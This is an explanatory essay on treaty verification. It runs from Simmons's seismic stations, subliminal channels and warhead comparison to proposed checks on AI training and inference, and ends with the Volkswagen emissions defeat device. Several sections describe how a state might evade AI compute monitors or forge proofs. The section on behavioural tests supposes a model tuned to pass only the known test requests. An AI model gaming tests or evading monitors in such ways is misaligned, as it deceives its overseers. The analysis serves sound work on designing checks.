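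The data from such a station must leave the country over lines that the host controls. The host could replace the recording of an explosion with data from a quiet day, so the *monitor*, the state that relies on the station, insists that the station's messages be protected against forgery. Ordinary encryption would do that, but it would also prevent the host from checking that the station reports only earth tremors, so the host insists on reading every message.

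An ordinary cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host that had the key in advance could forge messages as well as read them. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a compromise in which the host receives the key only after the message has gone out. The host must trust the monitor until then, and a long message could carry a lot of information out of the country before the host can read it.

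A *two-key* cipher removes the need for this temporary trust. One key encrypts, a different one decrypts, and knowing the decryption key does not help anyone work out the encryption key. The station then operates as follows:

1. It adds an agreed pattern to each reading, for example 16 zeros after 48 bits of data.
2. It encrypts all 64 bits with a key that the host does not know.
3. The host decrypts the message, sees that it contains only the expected reading, and forwards it.
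4. The monitor decrypts it too, and accepts it if the 16 zeros are there.

There are $2^{64}$ possible encrypted messages, and only $2^{48}$ of them decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros. A host that makes up a message at random therefore succeeds with probability $2^{-16}$, or one in 65,536. Each additional required zero halves that probability.

A toy version of RSA, a two-key cipher, shows how someone can read a message without being able to write one. Anyone can decrypt a message by cubing it and taking the remainder on division by 55. To send the reading 7, the station transmits 28, because 28³ leaves a remainder of 7. To forge the reading 9, the host would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 9. The station finds such numbers using a secret exponent, 27. With 55 the host could try every number, but real systems replace 55 with a product of two secret primes that is hundreds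 of digits long, and nobody knows an efficient way to forge a message without finding the primes.

The station therefore satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. Both sides can study the algorithm, and the only secret is a key inside the station. The host does not need the key to read all the data the station sends.

If the monitor also knows the key, it can fabricate a recording of an explosion and accuse the host, or the host can dismiss a genuine recording as a fabrication. Simmons described Sandia's solution, the result of nearly two decades of work, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). It links two or more authentication channels in a chain, so that each party contributes one and needs to trust only its own. A forgery then requires all the parties to collude, and an outside arbiter can rely on the recordings. No party ever has to keep any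 of the data secret from another.

The proof relies on Simmons's assumptions that a suitable data-collection system existed and that cheats could attack only the data. A host that tampers with the seismometer itself, by muffling the ground around it or opening it without triggering its alarms, can produce false readings that still pass authentication.

### The hidden channel

Simmons also discovered that a host can read every message and still miss information hidden in them. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a scheme in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

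ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) gives the fullest retelling. Trucks would move 100 missiles and many dummies among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit every silo. A sealed unit in each silo would sense whether a missile was present, and a Soviet-built cryptographic module would authenticate the answer. The Soviets would query every silo and expect no more than 100 positive replies.

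Simmons realised that the module could hide extra information in the authentication. Ten bits can identify one silo among 1,000, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. With ten hidden bits in each positive reply, the Soviets would need to target only 100 silos.

Some details of the story are doubtful. Simmons wrote it down about twenty years later, partly from notes he no longer understood, and a reader of ScienceBlogs objected that SALT II had not required such a cut in Minuteman missiles. The United States never adopted the scheme, and Simmons attributed this to its cost. The mathematics of the hidden channel does not depend on any of this.

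In the simplest version, the module secretly has two encryption keys, but the host believes it has only one. Either key turns a reading into an encrypted message that decrypts correctly. The module uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the expected reading and sees nothing wrong. The receiver encrypts the reading again with both keys to see which one the module used. Hiding the bit weakens authentication, because twice as many encrypted messages are acceptable. In the 64-bit example, a random forgery would succeed once in 32,768 attempts instead of once in 65,536.

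*Digital signatures*, which prove who sent a message, can hide much more. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the public information is a prime $p$, a number $w$, and $k$, the remainder of $w^u$ on division by $p$, where $u$ is the signer's secret. To sign a message $m$, the signer picks a random number $r$, takes $x$ as the remainder of $w^r$ on division by $p$, and finds $y$ from

$$m \equiv ux+ry \pmod{p-1}.$$

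The signature is the pair $(x,y)$. Checking it does not require $r$, so the signer can use the hidden message as $r$. A partner who knows $u$ can then recover the hidden message by solving the same equation.

With $p=23$, $w=5$ and $u=7$, a signer who wants to sign the message 9 and hide the number 3 sets $r=3$ and gets the signature (10, 9). The signature passes the public check, and the 10 looks to the host like the result of an ordinary random choice. The partner calculates $(9-7\times 10)/9$ modulo 22 and gets 3. Simmons showed that this channel can carry as much hidden information as the open message does. He reported that by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits.

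A host can close this channel by insisting on a scheme with exactly one valid signature for each message, as in the cubing example, or by helping to choose $r$. ScienceBlogs reports that the National Security Agency thought the leak in the silo scheme would have been easy to prevent. But to prevent it, the host has to know how the device makes its choices, which it can't learn from the output. The host also has to check the readings, since a seismometer could hide a message in their last digits. Having its own seismometer beside the first would help with that.

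### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

An information barrier hides the measurement from the inspector, but the inspector has to rely on the barrier. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids this problem by never recording the sensitive measurement. It is based on an idea from cryptography, the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

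Wellerstein's *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance* (2016) illustrates the idea with the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, in which readers search a crowded page for a man in a striped shirt. Someone who has found Waldo can cover the page with a large sheet that has a Waldo-shaped hole, so that others see him without learning where he is. But a cheat could put a different page under the sheet, so the trick lacks soundness. The warhead method needs protection against the same kind of substitution.

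The inspector first chooses a reference warhead, preferably at random from missiles on active duty, since a state is unlikely to deploy fakes. The comparison with an object awaiting dismantlement then proceeds as follows:

1. In private, the host prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors. Each detector already contains a number of counts, called the *preload*, which only the host knows.
2. The inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other object.
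3. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and adds further counts.
4. Both sides read the detectors. If the objects match and the host was honest, every detector shows about the same total, which both sides agreed beforehand.

Write $N$ for the agreed total and $s$ for the number of neutrons that a real warhead is expected to let through to a particular detector. The preload is $N-s$, so the total is

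$$(N-s)+s=N .$$

Since the total is $N$ everywhere, the inspector learns nothing about $s$ from it. If $N$ is 1,000 and a real warhead lets 600 neutrons through at one position, the host preloads 400. A fake that lets 700 through there gives a total of 1,100.

Random variation in neutron counts complicates this, because its size depends on the average count. If the host preloaded exactly 400 every time, all the variation would come from the warhead. It would typically be about $\sqrt{600}$, or 24, and an inspector could work out the 600 by repeating the test enough times. The host must therefore let the preload vary in the same random way, so that the total varies by about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32, whatever the warhead looks like. This variation also limits sensitivity, because an excess of 100 is only about three times as large. With ten times as many counts, the excess would be about ten times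 the variation.

The coin toss guards against substitution. To pass off a fake as a real warhead, the host needs one set of detectors that suits the fake and another that suits the real warhead, and each set must go behind the right object. The inspector assigns the sets by coin toss, so they end up behind the wrong objects half the time. Over ten rounds with fresh detectors, the host has less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping detection, even though it has read the whole procedure.

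An inspector who sees a mismatch, such as a total of 1,100 at one position, learns that the two objects differ there by about 100 counts. Even a genuine warhead could reveal part of its outline if the host places it crookedly, so an honest host has to align the objects carefully to keep its secrets.

Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the method at Princeton in 2016, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium stacked in different patterns in place of warheads. They fired 14-million-electronvolt neutrons through the cubes at detectors containing a gel in which neutrons leave small bubbles. Wellerstein notes that the test used seven detectors. Matching patterns gave the expected flat result, and the detectors picked out patterns that did not match. Since the detectors contained no electronics, neither side had to search them for hidden circuits. The experiment showed that the comparison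 works on simple shapes, but it did not involve plutonium or a host trying to cheat.

A rival design achieves the cancellation with a solid object. MIT's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing* (2018) describes lining up a warhead's plutonium core with a specially made "reciprocal" with opposite characteristics. The reciprocal is thin where the core is thick, so a beam that passes through both emerges as if it had passed through a uniform slab. The host must then keep the reciprocal's shape secret from the inspector.

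These methods differ in what they keep secret and from whom:

| Equipment | Open to both sides | Secret | Whose secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic station | Algorithm, decryption keys, all readings | Keys that authenticate the readings | Each party's own |
| Information barrier | Design and pass criteria | The measurement behind the light | The host's |
| Warhead comparison | Method, detectors, agreed total | Warhead design and preload | The host's |
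| Warhead comparison | The odds of the coin toss | The result, until the host has prepared the detectors | The inspector's |

The inspector gains nothing in any of these cases by hiding how the equipment works. Most of the secrecy in the warhead methods protects the host, and Wellerstein admits that the methods are a contortion to get around it. If the nuclear powers shared their designs, inspectors could simply look. He says they won't, partly because a state that knew exactly what was in a warhead might work out how many neutrons would disable it, and partly because other countries could learn from the details. He adds that such methods would be useful even without the secrets, because they remove the need for trust.

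### Approved devices that are easy to defeat

A device can be approved by both sides and still be flawed. Johnston and Warner studied many hundreds of *seals*, which are meant to show whether somebody has opened a container, not to keep anyone out. Most had serious design flaws and were easy to *spoof*, so an intruder could open the container and leave the seal looking untouched. The people who install and inspect seals almost always lack the training to notice this. Johnston and Warner conclude that most seal programmes, including nuclear ones, are largely "security theater", which looks like protection but barely hinders a determined cheat.

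Ifft is more confident. He describes a seal that inspectors used under the START treaties, made from a loop of fibre-optic cable. A connector crushes the ends of the fibres together in a unique pattern that inspectors photograph and compare later. He also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has used tens of thousands of tags and seals. However, a successful spoof leaves a seal that looks intact, so inspectors can't tell from a long record of intact seals how many the hosts have defeated. The crushed fibres may well be much harder to copy than a sticker, but somebody has to try copying them to find out.

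Johnston and Warner also score security measures against their full checklist of 25 warning signs. They think 17 apply to information barriers and 16 to typical nuclear seal programmes, compared with six for the rule that nobody may handle nuclear material alone. They wrote the list and did the scoring themselves, so the scores are only their opinion, and their experience of defeating seals is better evidence.

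Hiding a seal's design from the host, so that it has to attack the seal without a manual, would work only until the first installation or soon after. The host has the seal in its own building, often for months between visits, and can take apart any spares it gets hold of. Johnston and Warner know how weak the seals are only because they were able to handle and attack them. If the designs had stayed secret, the flaws would still be there, and the inspectors would be less likely to know about them.

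Opening equipment to the host is a good way to certify it, because a host that discovers a hidden transmitter has good reason to complain. It helps much less with authentication, because a host that can spoof a seal will keep quiet. The inspector's own testers therefore have to find the flaw before both sides approve the design. After that, the inspector can't repair it without the host's agreement, and asking for the repair reveals where the flaw is.

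## Which checks on AI development survive being known

Most of the equipment for monitoring AI chips does not exist yet, so engineers can still look for flaws before a treaty fixes the design. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) think that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research before they can be used. That leaves time to work out what a state would gain from reading about each one.

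### What an agreement would check, and against whom

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. *Training* adjusts the weights step by step until the model does well on its training data, and *inference* means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both need specialised chips in data centres. *Compute* can mean either the chips or the amount of calculation they do.

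Scher and Thiergart examine three things an agreement might require states to show: where their AI chips are, that known chips are not running training above an agreed size, or that reported test results come from the model they claim to have tested. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a training run only as a rough proxy for danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that any threshold on training compute will need continual adjustment, and eventually tests of what models can do, because models well below the threshold can pose significant risks.

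Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job differently. An inspector has to confirm that declared work happened as declared and that it obeyed the rules. The inspector must also rule out undeclared work in known data centres, and hidden chips elsewhere. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and propose six largely independent layers of verification:

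| Layer | How it would work | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices copy the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate the total work, for comparison with declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved, and the analysis probably needs trusted computers |
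| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Results depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence by their own means | Third parties find the evidence hard to check |

Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. Baker and colleagues found a plausible workaround for every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could circumvent the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

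Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine the most capable states trying to evade the checks, with the chips in their own buildings. Such a state might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project, and potentially billions more on getting past the checks. A good check should therefore make a violation many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. They also warn against inferring what a state could do from what AI companies do today. A state may accept a slow training method that a company might avoid to save money, if the method hides the run.

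The United States and China have not agreed to any of these checks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two sides to set up a way to notify each other of AI incidents, not comprehensive governance. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the notification mechanism was still not operational in mid-November.

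After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, President Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described one concrete result, an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Monitoring chips would do little to verify that agreement, because it concerns who gives an order, not how much computing a state does.

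American companies have gone a little further at home. In December, six of them agreed with the White House to hire external auditors for model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the agreement gives neither government any right to inspect the other's data centres.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

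The idea of policing AI training by monitoring compute goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). One of its main tools is *partial re-execution*, in which the inspector reruns selected parts of a declared workload to see whether they reproduce the recorded results. In outline:

1. During training, the state regularly saves a snapshot of the weights, along with the code and data that lead from each snapshot to the next.
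2. It sends the inspector a *hash* of each record. A hash is a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different record with the same one.
3. The inspector picks segments of the training run at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust reruns those segments and compares the results with the saved snapshots.

The inspector keeps only the draw secret, and only until the state has sent its hashes. As with the 1,000 segments discussed earlier, studying the rest of the method helps the state only if it learns to make forgeries that pass. Researchers have already fooled some early versions of the technique, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool it as an open problem.

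Even an honest rerun may not match the original exactly. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the answer. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format has too few digits to keep the extra 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. An inspector who allows for such differences may also miss small changes made by a forger, so it helps if both sides can make the calculation exactly repeatable.

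Rerunning a declared segment cannot reveal a second training run that the state left out of its records. *Compute accounting* addresses this by checking that declared workloads add up to all the work the known chips could have done.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and operates for 30 days, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspector can confirm how 6.9 million of them were used, 300,000 remain unexplained, which is too few for a forbidden run that needs 2 million.

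A state that knows this method also knows how much slack it leaves, and can plan a violation that fits within it. The slack grows with the number of chips. With a million chips over a year, the same unexplained share of about 4% comes to 365 million chip-hours, far more than the forbidden run in the example needs. The state may also claim that honest work took longer than necessary. To catch this, the inspector needs a good estimate of how fast the declared work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as another open problem. Power meters help measure the total, but they can't show whether the chips spent their time efficiently.

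The accounts also cover only chips that the inspector knows about. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors visit declared data centres, check for a random sample of the expected chips, and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. They think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than looking for secret data centres, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. But millions of older chips are already in circulation, and nobody has kept a central record of them. Inspectors may also need to count fairly small sites, because several groups of around 5,000 chips could work together on one large run.

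### Recognising a workload or limiting it

*Workload classification* is an attempt to infer what chips are doing from external signs such as power use or network traffic. Training and inference often produce different patterns, so an inspector could record many examples of each and train a program to tell them apart. The host would not have to reveal its code or weights.

A state that knows which patterns the program relies on can try to change them. It might make its forbidden training resemble inference, though this would slow the training. Even if the disguise doubled the length of the run, that would be a small delay compared with the hundredfold one that Scher and Thiergart want. They think that classification by power use is probably difficult against a capable state. Temporary access to the code would help, since inspectors could collect correctly labelled examples from the data centre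 itself. But those examples would come from workloads that the state was willing to run in front of inspectors, and a classifier may do much worse on a workload designed to deceive it.

Hiding the classifier's details would make it harder to design a disguise, at least at first. The protection would last only until the host state guessed or learned which measurements mattered, and it has to approve the sensors that take them.

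Scher and Thiergart think it is more promising to limit how much data a group of chips can exchange with the outside. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a very slow link to other groups. A chatbot can work through such a link because text takes up little space. Training a large model across many groups is much harder, because the groups must keep sharing *gradients*, the calculated corrections to the weights.

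Suppose a group's outside link carries one megabyte per second. Writing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of words) per second, at four bytes each, would use less than half of this capacity. Now suppose the group is training a model with 100 billion weights and must send a two-byte gradient for each weight at every update. Each update would require sending 200 gigabytes, which would take about 2.3 days. Communication alone would take more than 600 years for a run of 100,000 updates.

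Knowing every number in that calculation does not let the state send 200 gigabytes any faster. The bandwidth limit restricts what the state can do, whereas a classifier leaves the state free to train and works only if it recognises the result.

Bandwidth limits can still fail if the inspector overestimates how much communication training needs. If engineers found a way to train with a thousandth of the communication, the 600 years would shrink to less than eight months. The inspector therefore has to set the limit with future methods in mind, and may have to lower it later. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training threatens many of the checks they describe.

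The chips in each group can still work together at full speed. In a year, 128 chips provide about 1.1 million chip-hours, enough to train a smaller model with little use of the outside link. The bandwidth limit does not prevent someone from using a hidden cable, so inspectors need physical access to the equipment and must keep monitoring it. The limit also hinders some legitimate work, since inference on video needs much more bandwidth than inference on text.

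### Taps on the network and security inside the chip

An inspector who needs more than totals could install network taps to copy the data passing between chips. Analysts would compare the copy with the declared workload. The host will worry about what the tap collects, because the traffic can reveal the host's models and data. It will also worry about what the tap sends out, for the reasons Simmons found in seismic stations.

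The tap could ease the first worry by storing only hashes of the traffic while the host keeps the full record. When the inspector later asks for the traffic from a randomly chosen hour, the host delivers it to a jointly secured computer, which checks it against the hashes and reruns the work.

Both sides still have to trust whatever makes the fingerprints. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to make them without a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints are meant to provide raw evidence of how a cluster used its compute, and later checks would be needed to establish whether the declared work was correct and allowed.

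With taps, the inspector keeps two secrets, the draw and any key that authenticates the tap's records. A state that has read the design still can't alter those records without the key, so to cheat it has to produce traffic that fits its declaration while the chips do something else. Nobody yet knows how well an inspector could detect this. Baker and colleagues say that proving from the traffic that a cluster ran *only* the claimed workload is an unsolved problem.

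Security features inside the chips could give the inspector more detail. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved software, and *Confidential Computing* protects a program and its data from the machine's owner while the program runs. With both, a chip could log its work and sign the log with a private key.

Chips could use the same key to prove roughly where they are. Servers around the world would send a chip a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A state that knows how the check works can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. If the state extracts the key, however, a different machine near the server can answer in the chip's place.

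The check therefore depends entirely on a key inside a device that the inspected state owns and can take apart at leisure. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a private key of this kind. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well the chip protects it, and think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. Giving every chip its own key limits the damage if a state extracts just one. But engineers who can extract the key from one H100 can probably do the same to the rest, and an inspector can't easily replace a million chips.

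Tamper-proof enclosures could make such an attack harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor mounted beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. They estimate that developing the device would take one to two years, and that manufacturing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. Both sides would have to make sure that the supplier had not left a backdoor. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop open-source designs for the security features and a method to check that a finished chip matches its published design. A state could then examine everything except the keys, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, but someone would still have to test whether the published design protects the keys from a determined owner.

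### Proofs of inference and training

A *succinct proof* removes the need to trust the host's hardware. The party that did a calculation produces a short certificate that anyone can check quickly. The proof can also be zero-knowledge, like the warhead comparison, so that the model stays secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a committed model produced a given output, proofs that each training step used the committed data and weights, and proofs of some property of the training.

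A state gains nothing from reading about such a system unless it can break the underlying mathematics, so these proofs come closest to the soundness defined at the start. But they are extremely slow to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that making one typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. It cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one inference by a language model with up to 13 billion weights.

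A proof that takes less computation may establish something other than what an inspector needs to know. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines a proof that a model with committed weights reaches a claimed score on specified text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that the computation needed for this kind of proof need not grow with the number of training steps, and that an auditor can choose the test inputs. A state could use such a proof to show how well its model performs without disclosing the weights, but the proof would not show how much compute the state had used to train the model or rule out that it had trained a better one elsewhere.

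#### Checking a random path

Anchuri and colleagues, writing in March 2026, save time by checking only part of the calculation. A neural network computes in layers of units called *neurons*. Each neuron $j$ holds a number $a_j$, its *activation*, which depends on the activations of the neurons that feed into it:

$$a_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $i$, and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The check proceeds as follows:

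1. The server runs the model and commits to all the activations with hashes, in a way that lets it reveal a few of them later.
2. The client, who corresponds to the inspector, picks a random neuron in the output layer and checks its activation against the formula, using the correct weights.
3. The client picks one of the neurons feeding into it at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

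For example, a neuron might have two inputs, 4 and 3, with weights of 0.5 and 2. If $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the activation must be $0.5 \times 4 + 2 \times 3 = 8$, and a server that reports 9 fails the check.

An earlier idea was to check single neurons anywhere in the network. In experiments, however, models typically differed only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would often pass even when the output was wrong. A path through the network always includes the late layers, and it links the output to an input the client already knows.

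The method reduces the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds, though the proofs are moderately larger. It also reveals some of the model's internal numbers, which a state may refuse to allow. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge techniques could prevent this disclosure with some extra overhead.

Anchuri and colleagues claim only what they call *other-model soundness*, which is narrower than full soundness. It means that the client can detect a server that used a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the intended one. This assumes that such models also differ in their activations, in a way that a few random checks will reveal. Tests on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, a language model, supported the assumption. A server might instead invent activations to pass the check. The researchers tried several natural ways of doing this and none succeeded,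 but they only conjecture that the task is hard, and leave full soundness open.

That gap matters more under a treaty than in ordinary business. A cloud company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model for many customers will face many checks. If each has an independent 1% chance of catching the substitution, the probability that 500 checks catch it is above 99%. But a state that finds one reliable way to forge the activations will pass all 500. A state could also alter a model so that it behaves differently only on a few forbidden tasks, and the guarantee does not cover such a small change.

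The same paper describes a method for settling disputes between two servers that claim different results. A referee repeatedly narrows down where their calculations diverge until it finds the first step on which they disagree, and needs to redo only that step. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size, so seven billion steps would need about 33 rounds if each round halved the range. The referee needs to know that one server is honest, but not which one. The method suits rivals who don't trust each other, but both must be able to run the model, and a state is unlikely to give its rival the weights.

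#### Recording every training step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system for checking training. Liu and Sharma designed it to help machine learning researchers check one another's claims, not for treaties. For every update to the weights, their software stores fingerprints of the weights before the update, the data used, and the weights afterwards. After the fingerprints are stored, a random draw decides whether to replay the update and check it. In their experiments, the software replayed 1% of updates.

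To avoid storing the full weights each time, the software multiplies them by a fixed matrix and fingerprints the much smaller result, which Liu and Sharma call a *sketch*. They prove that a change confined to a few weights always alters the sketch. A cheat must therefore alter either the sketch or many weights, and replay can detect a change to many weights more easily.

They also prove a soundness theorem, which bounds the chance that a record with at least $k$ invalid updates will pass. If a replay always exposes an invalid update, the replays alone miss all $k$ with probability $0.99^k$, which is 99% for one invalid update, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. The system is therefore much better at catching a state that trained on a large amount of undeclared data than one that needed only a single undeclared update.

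The theorem assumes that the cheat has limited computing power and can't break standard cryptography. Each run also gets only one registered attempt, and abandoning it counts as a failure, since otherwise a cheat could restart until the draw was favourable. Under a treaty, this rule would have to account for honest runs that stop because hardware breaks down.

Liu and Sharma tested their system on a model with 100 million weights, against an attacker who had full knowledge of the sketch and searched for harmful changes it would miss. The system detected every attempt they report. The test follows the advice of Carlini and colleagues to assume an attacker who has adapted to the defence. However, the model was small, and the attackers were the system's designers.

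For a model with about two billion weights, training on two chips took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures depend on a shortcut in securing the *attester*, a component that runs on the trainer's own computer, signs the records and holds secret material that goes into the random draws. The theorem assumes that a cryptographic proof secures the attester. To make the system fast, Liu and Sharma instead used an *obfuscated* program, written to be very hard to understand or alter, and assumed that the trainer can't forge its behaviour.

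For an arms inspector, that assumption means relying on security through obscurity in software installed in the inspected state's own data centre, though a university reviewer may find it reasonable. Attackers have often extracted secrets from obfuscated programs, and a state that recovered the attester's secrets could work out which updates the software was going to check. The overhead was therefore measured for a version that a rich state may be able to defeat, and Liu and Sharma do not give a comparable figure for the version in the theorem.

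An inspector could keep the draw outside the building by waiting for each record to arrive before choosing whether to replay that update on a jointly trusted computer. The state would then have nothing to extract, but it would have to save enough data for any update to be replayed, and Liu and Sharma built their system largely to avoid storing that much. Both versions verify only the recorded run, so the inspector still needs compute accounting to rule out another run on other chips.

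### Whether a fully informed state is too strict a test

Almost nothing in this field passes a test that assumes an opposing state with billions of dollars and a complete set of plans. People who build these tools could fairly object that such a strict standard will discourage useful work. Scher and Thiergart say that measures that fall short of their hundredfold target could still be useful, especially in combination. Many of the same tools could also help a government regulate its own companies, which have less money and fewer spies than a state. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing. If negotiators wait for a finished system, they may miss the moment when both governments are willing to sign.

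A state under inspection is likely to know how the checks work. Its engineers will examine every device before approving it and will then have the device in their own buildings for years. They can also read the research. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred policies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on verification "could serve as a guide for evaders". A check on the United States or China therefore has to work even if the state has read these papers.

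Combining weak checks also helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If three checks each miss a violation 30% of the time, and their misses are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But a state that knows all three will look for a violation that gets past every one, and may find one. Adding a check is still worthwhile if it makes that search much harder, as a bandwidth limit might when added to a classifier.

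The objection is right that states needn't wait for a perfect tool before trying one. They could start with power meters and partial re-execution at a few volunteer data centres, as long as neither side relaxes its own precautions because of the results. Baker and colleagues recommend such pilot programmes, and also recommend having companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a public contest try to defeat the proposed systems. The attackers should get the full design and plenty of time and money, because a brief attempt by a small team would reveal little about what a state could do in a year.

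## Tests of AI models whose content must stay hidden

A bandwidth limit still works when the inspected state knows its full design, but a test of how an AI model behaves is much easier to defeat if the state knows what the test contains. Suppose an inspector sends a model 500 requests to find out whether it will help someone build a biological weapon. If the state has seen the requests, it can train the model to refuse those 500 without changing the rest of its behaviour. The model then gets a perfect score but is as dangerous as before.

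Let $p$ be the share of requests, out of all those the model might meet in use, on which it gives forbidden help. If the state first fixes the model and the inspector then draws $n$ requests at random from that whole range, the model passes without a slip with probability

$$(1-p)^n .$$

If the model misbehaves on 5% of requests ($p$ = 5%), its probability of passing a hidden test of 100 requests is 0.6%. If the state knows the requests in advance, the probability is 1, whatever $p$ is. Even a properly hidden test often misses rare misbehaviour, though. With $p$ at 0.1%, the model passes 100 requests about 90% of the time.

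Testers often use a *held-out test*, whose questions they withhold from the developer. This seems to make the test a secret method, which would conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle. Car regulators faced the same problem well before AI developers did.

### Volkswagen and the published driving cycle

Before selling a new car in the United States, a manufacturer must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car meets limits on pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. In the standard test, the car's wheels turn on a set of rollers, called a *dynamometer*, while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published sequence of speeds, called a *driving cycle*.

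Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test cycle. The details come from a statement of facts that the company accepted in its January 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice. In 2006, supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter American NOx limits due in 2007 and attract enough buyers. They knew that regulators would use specific, published cycles, so their engineers gave the car two modes. When the software recognised a test, the car kept its NOx within the limit. Otherwise it turned its emission controls down, and NOx sometimes reached 35 times the limit. Some engineers objected, but at a meeting in about November 2006 a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

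Passing the test this way was much cheaper than building a clean car. The larger engines reduced NOx by spraying a urea solution into the exhaust, and spraying it constantly would have required a bigger tank and left less room in the boot.

In 2012, parts began to fail on some customers' Volkswagens, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. They also made recognition more reliable by having the software check the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. A supervisor approved this in about April 2013. Volkswagen later installed it during maintenance on cars already in use, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

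If the EPA had kept the test's sequence of speeds secret but run it on the same rollers, the car could still have detected the test through its steering check.

Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, including city centres, a highway and a mountain road (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They also had two of the cars tested on the official cycle at a state laboratory.

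| Car | NOx on the road | NOx on the official cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than half the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route | Not tested |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as it did in the laboratory. The road tests were easier in one respect, because they began with warm engines, while the official cycle includes a cold start, when engines usually emit more NOx. WVU Today (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

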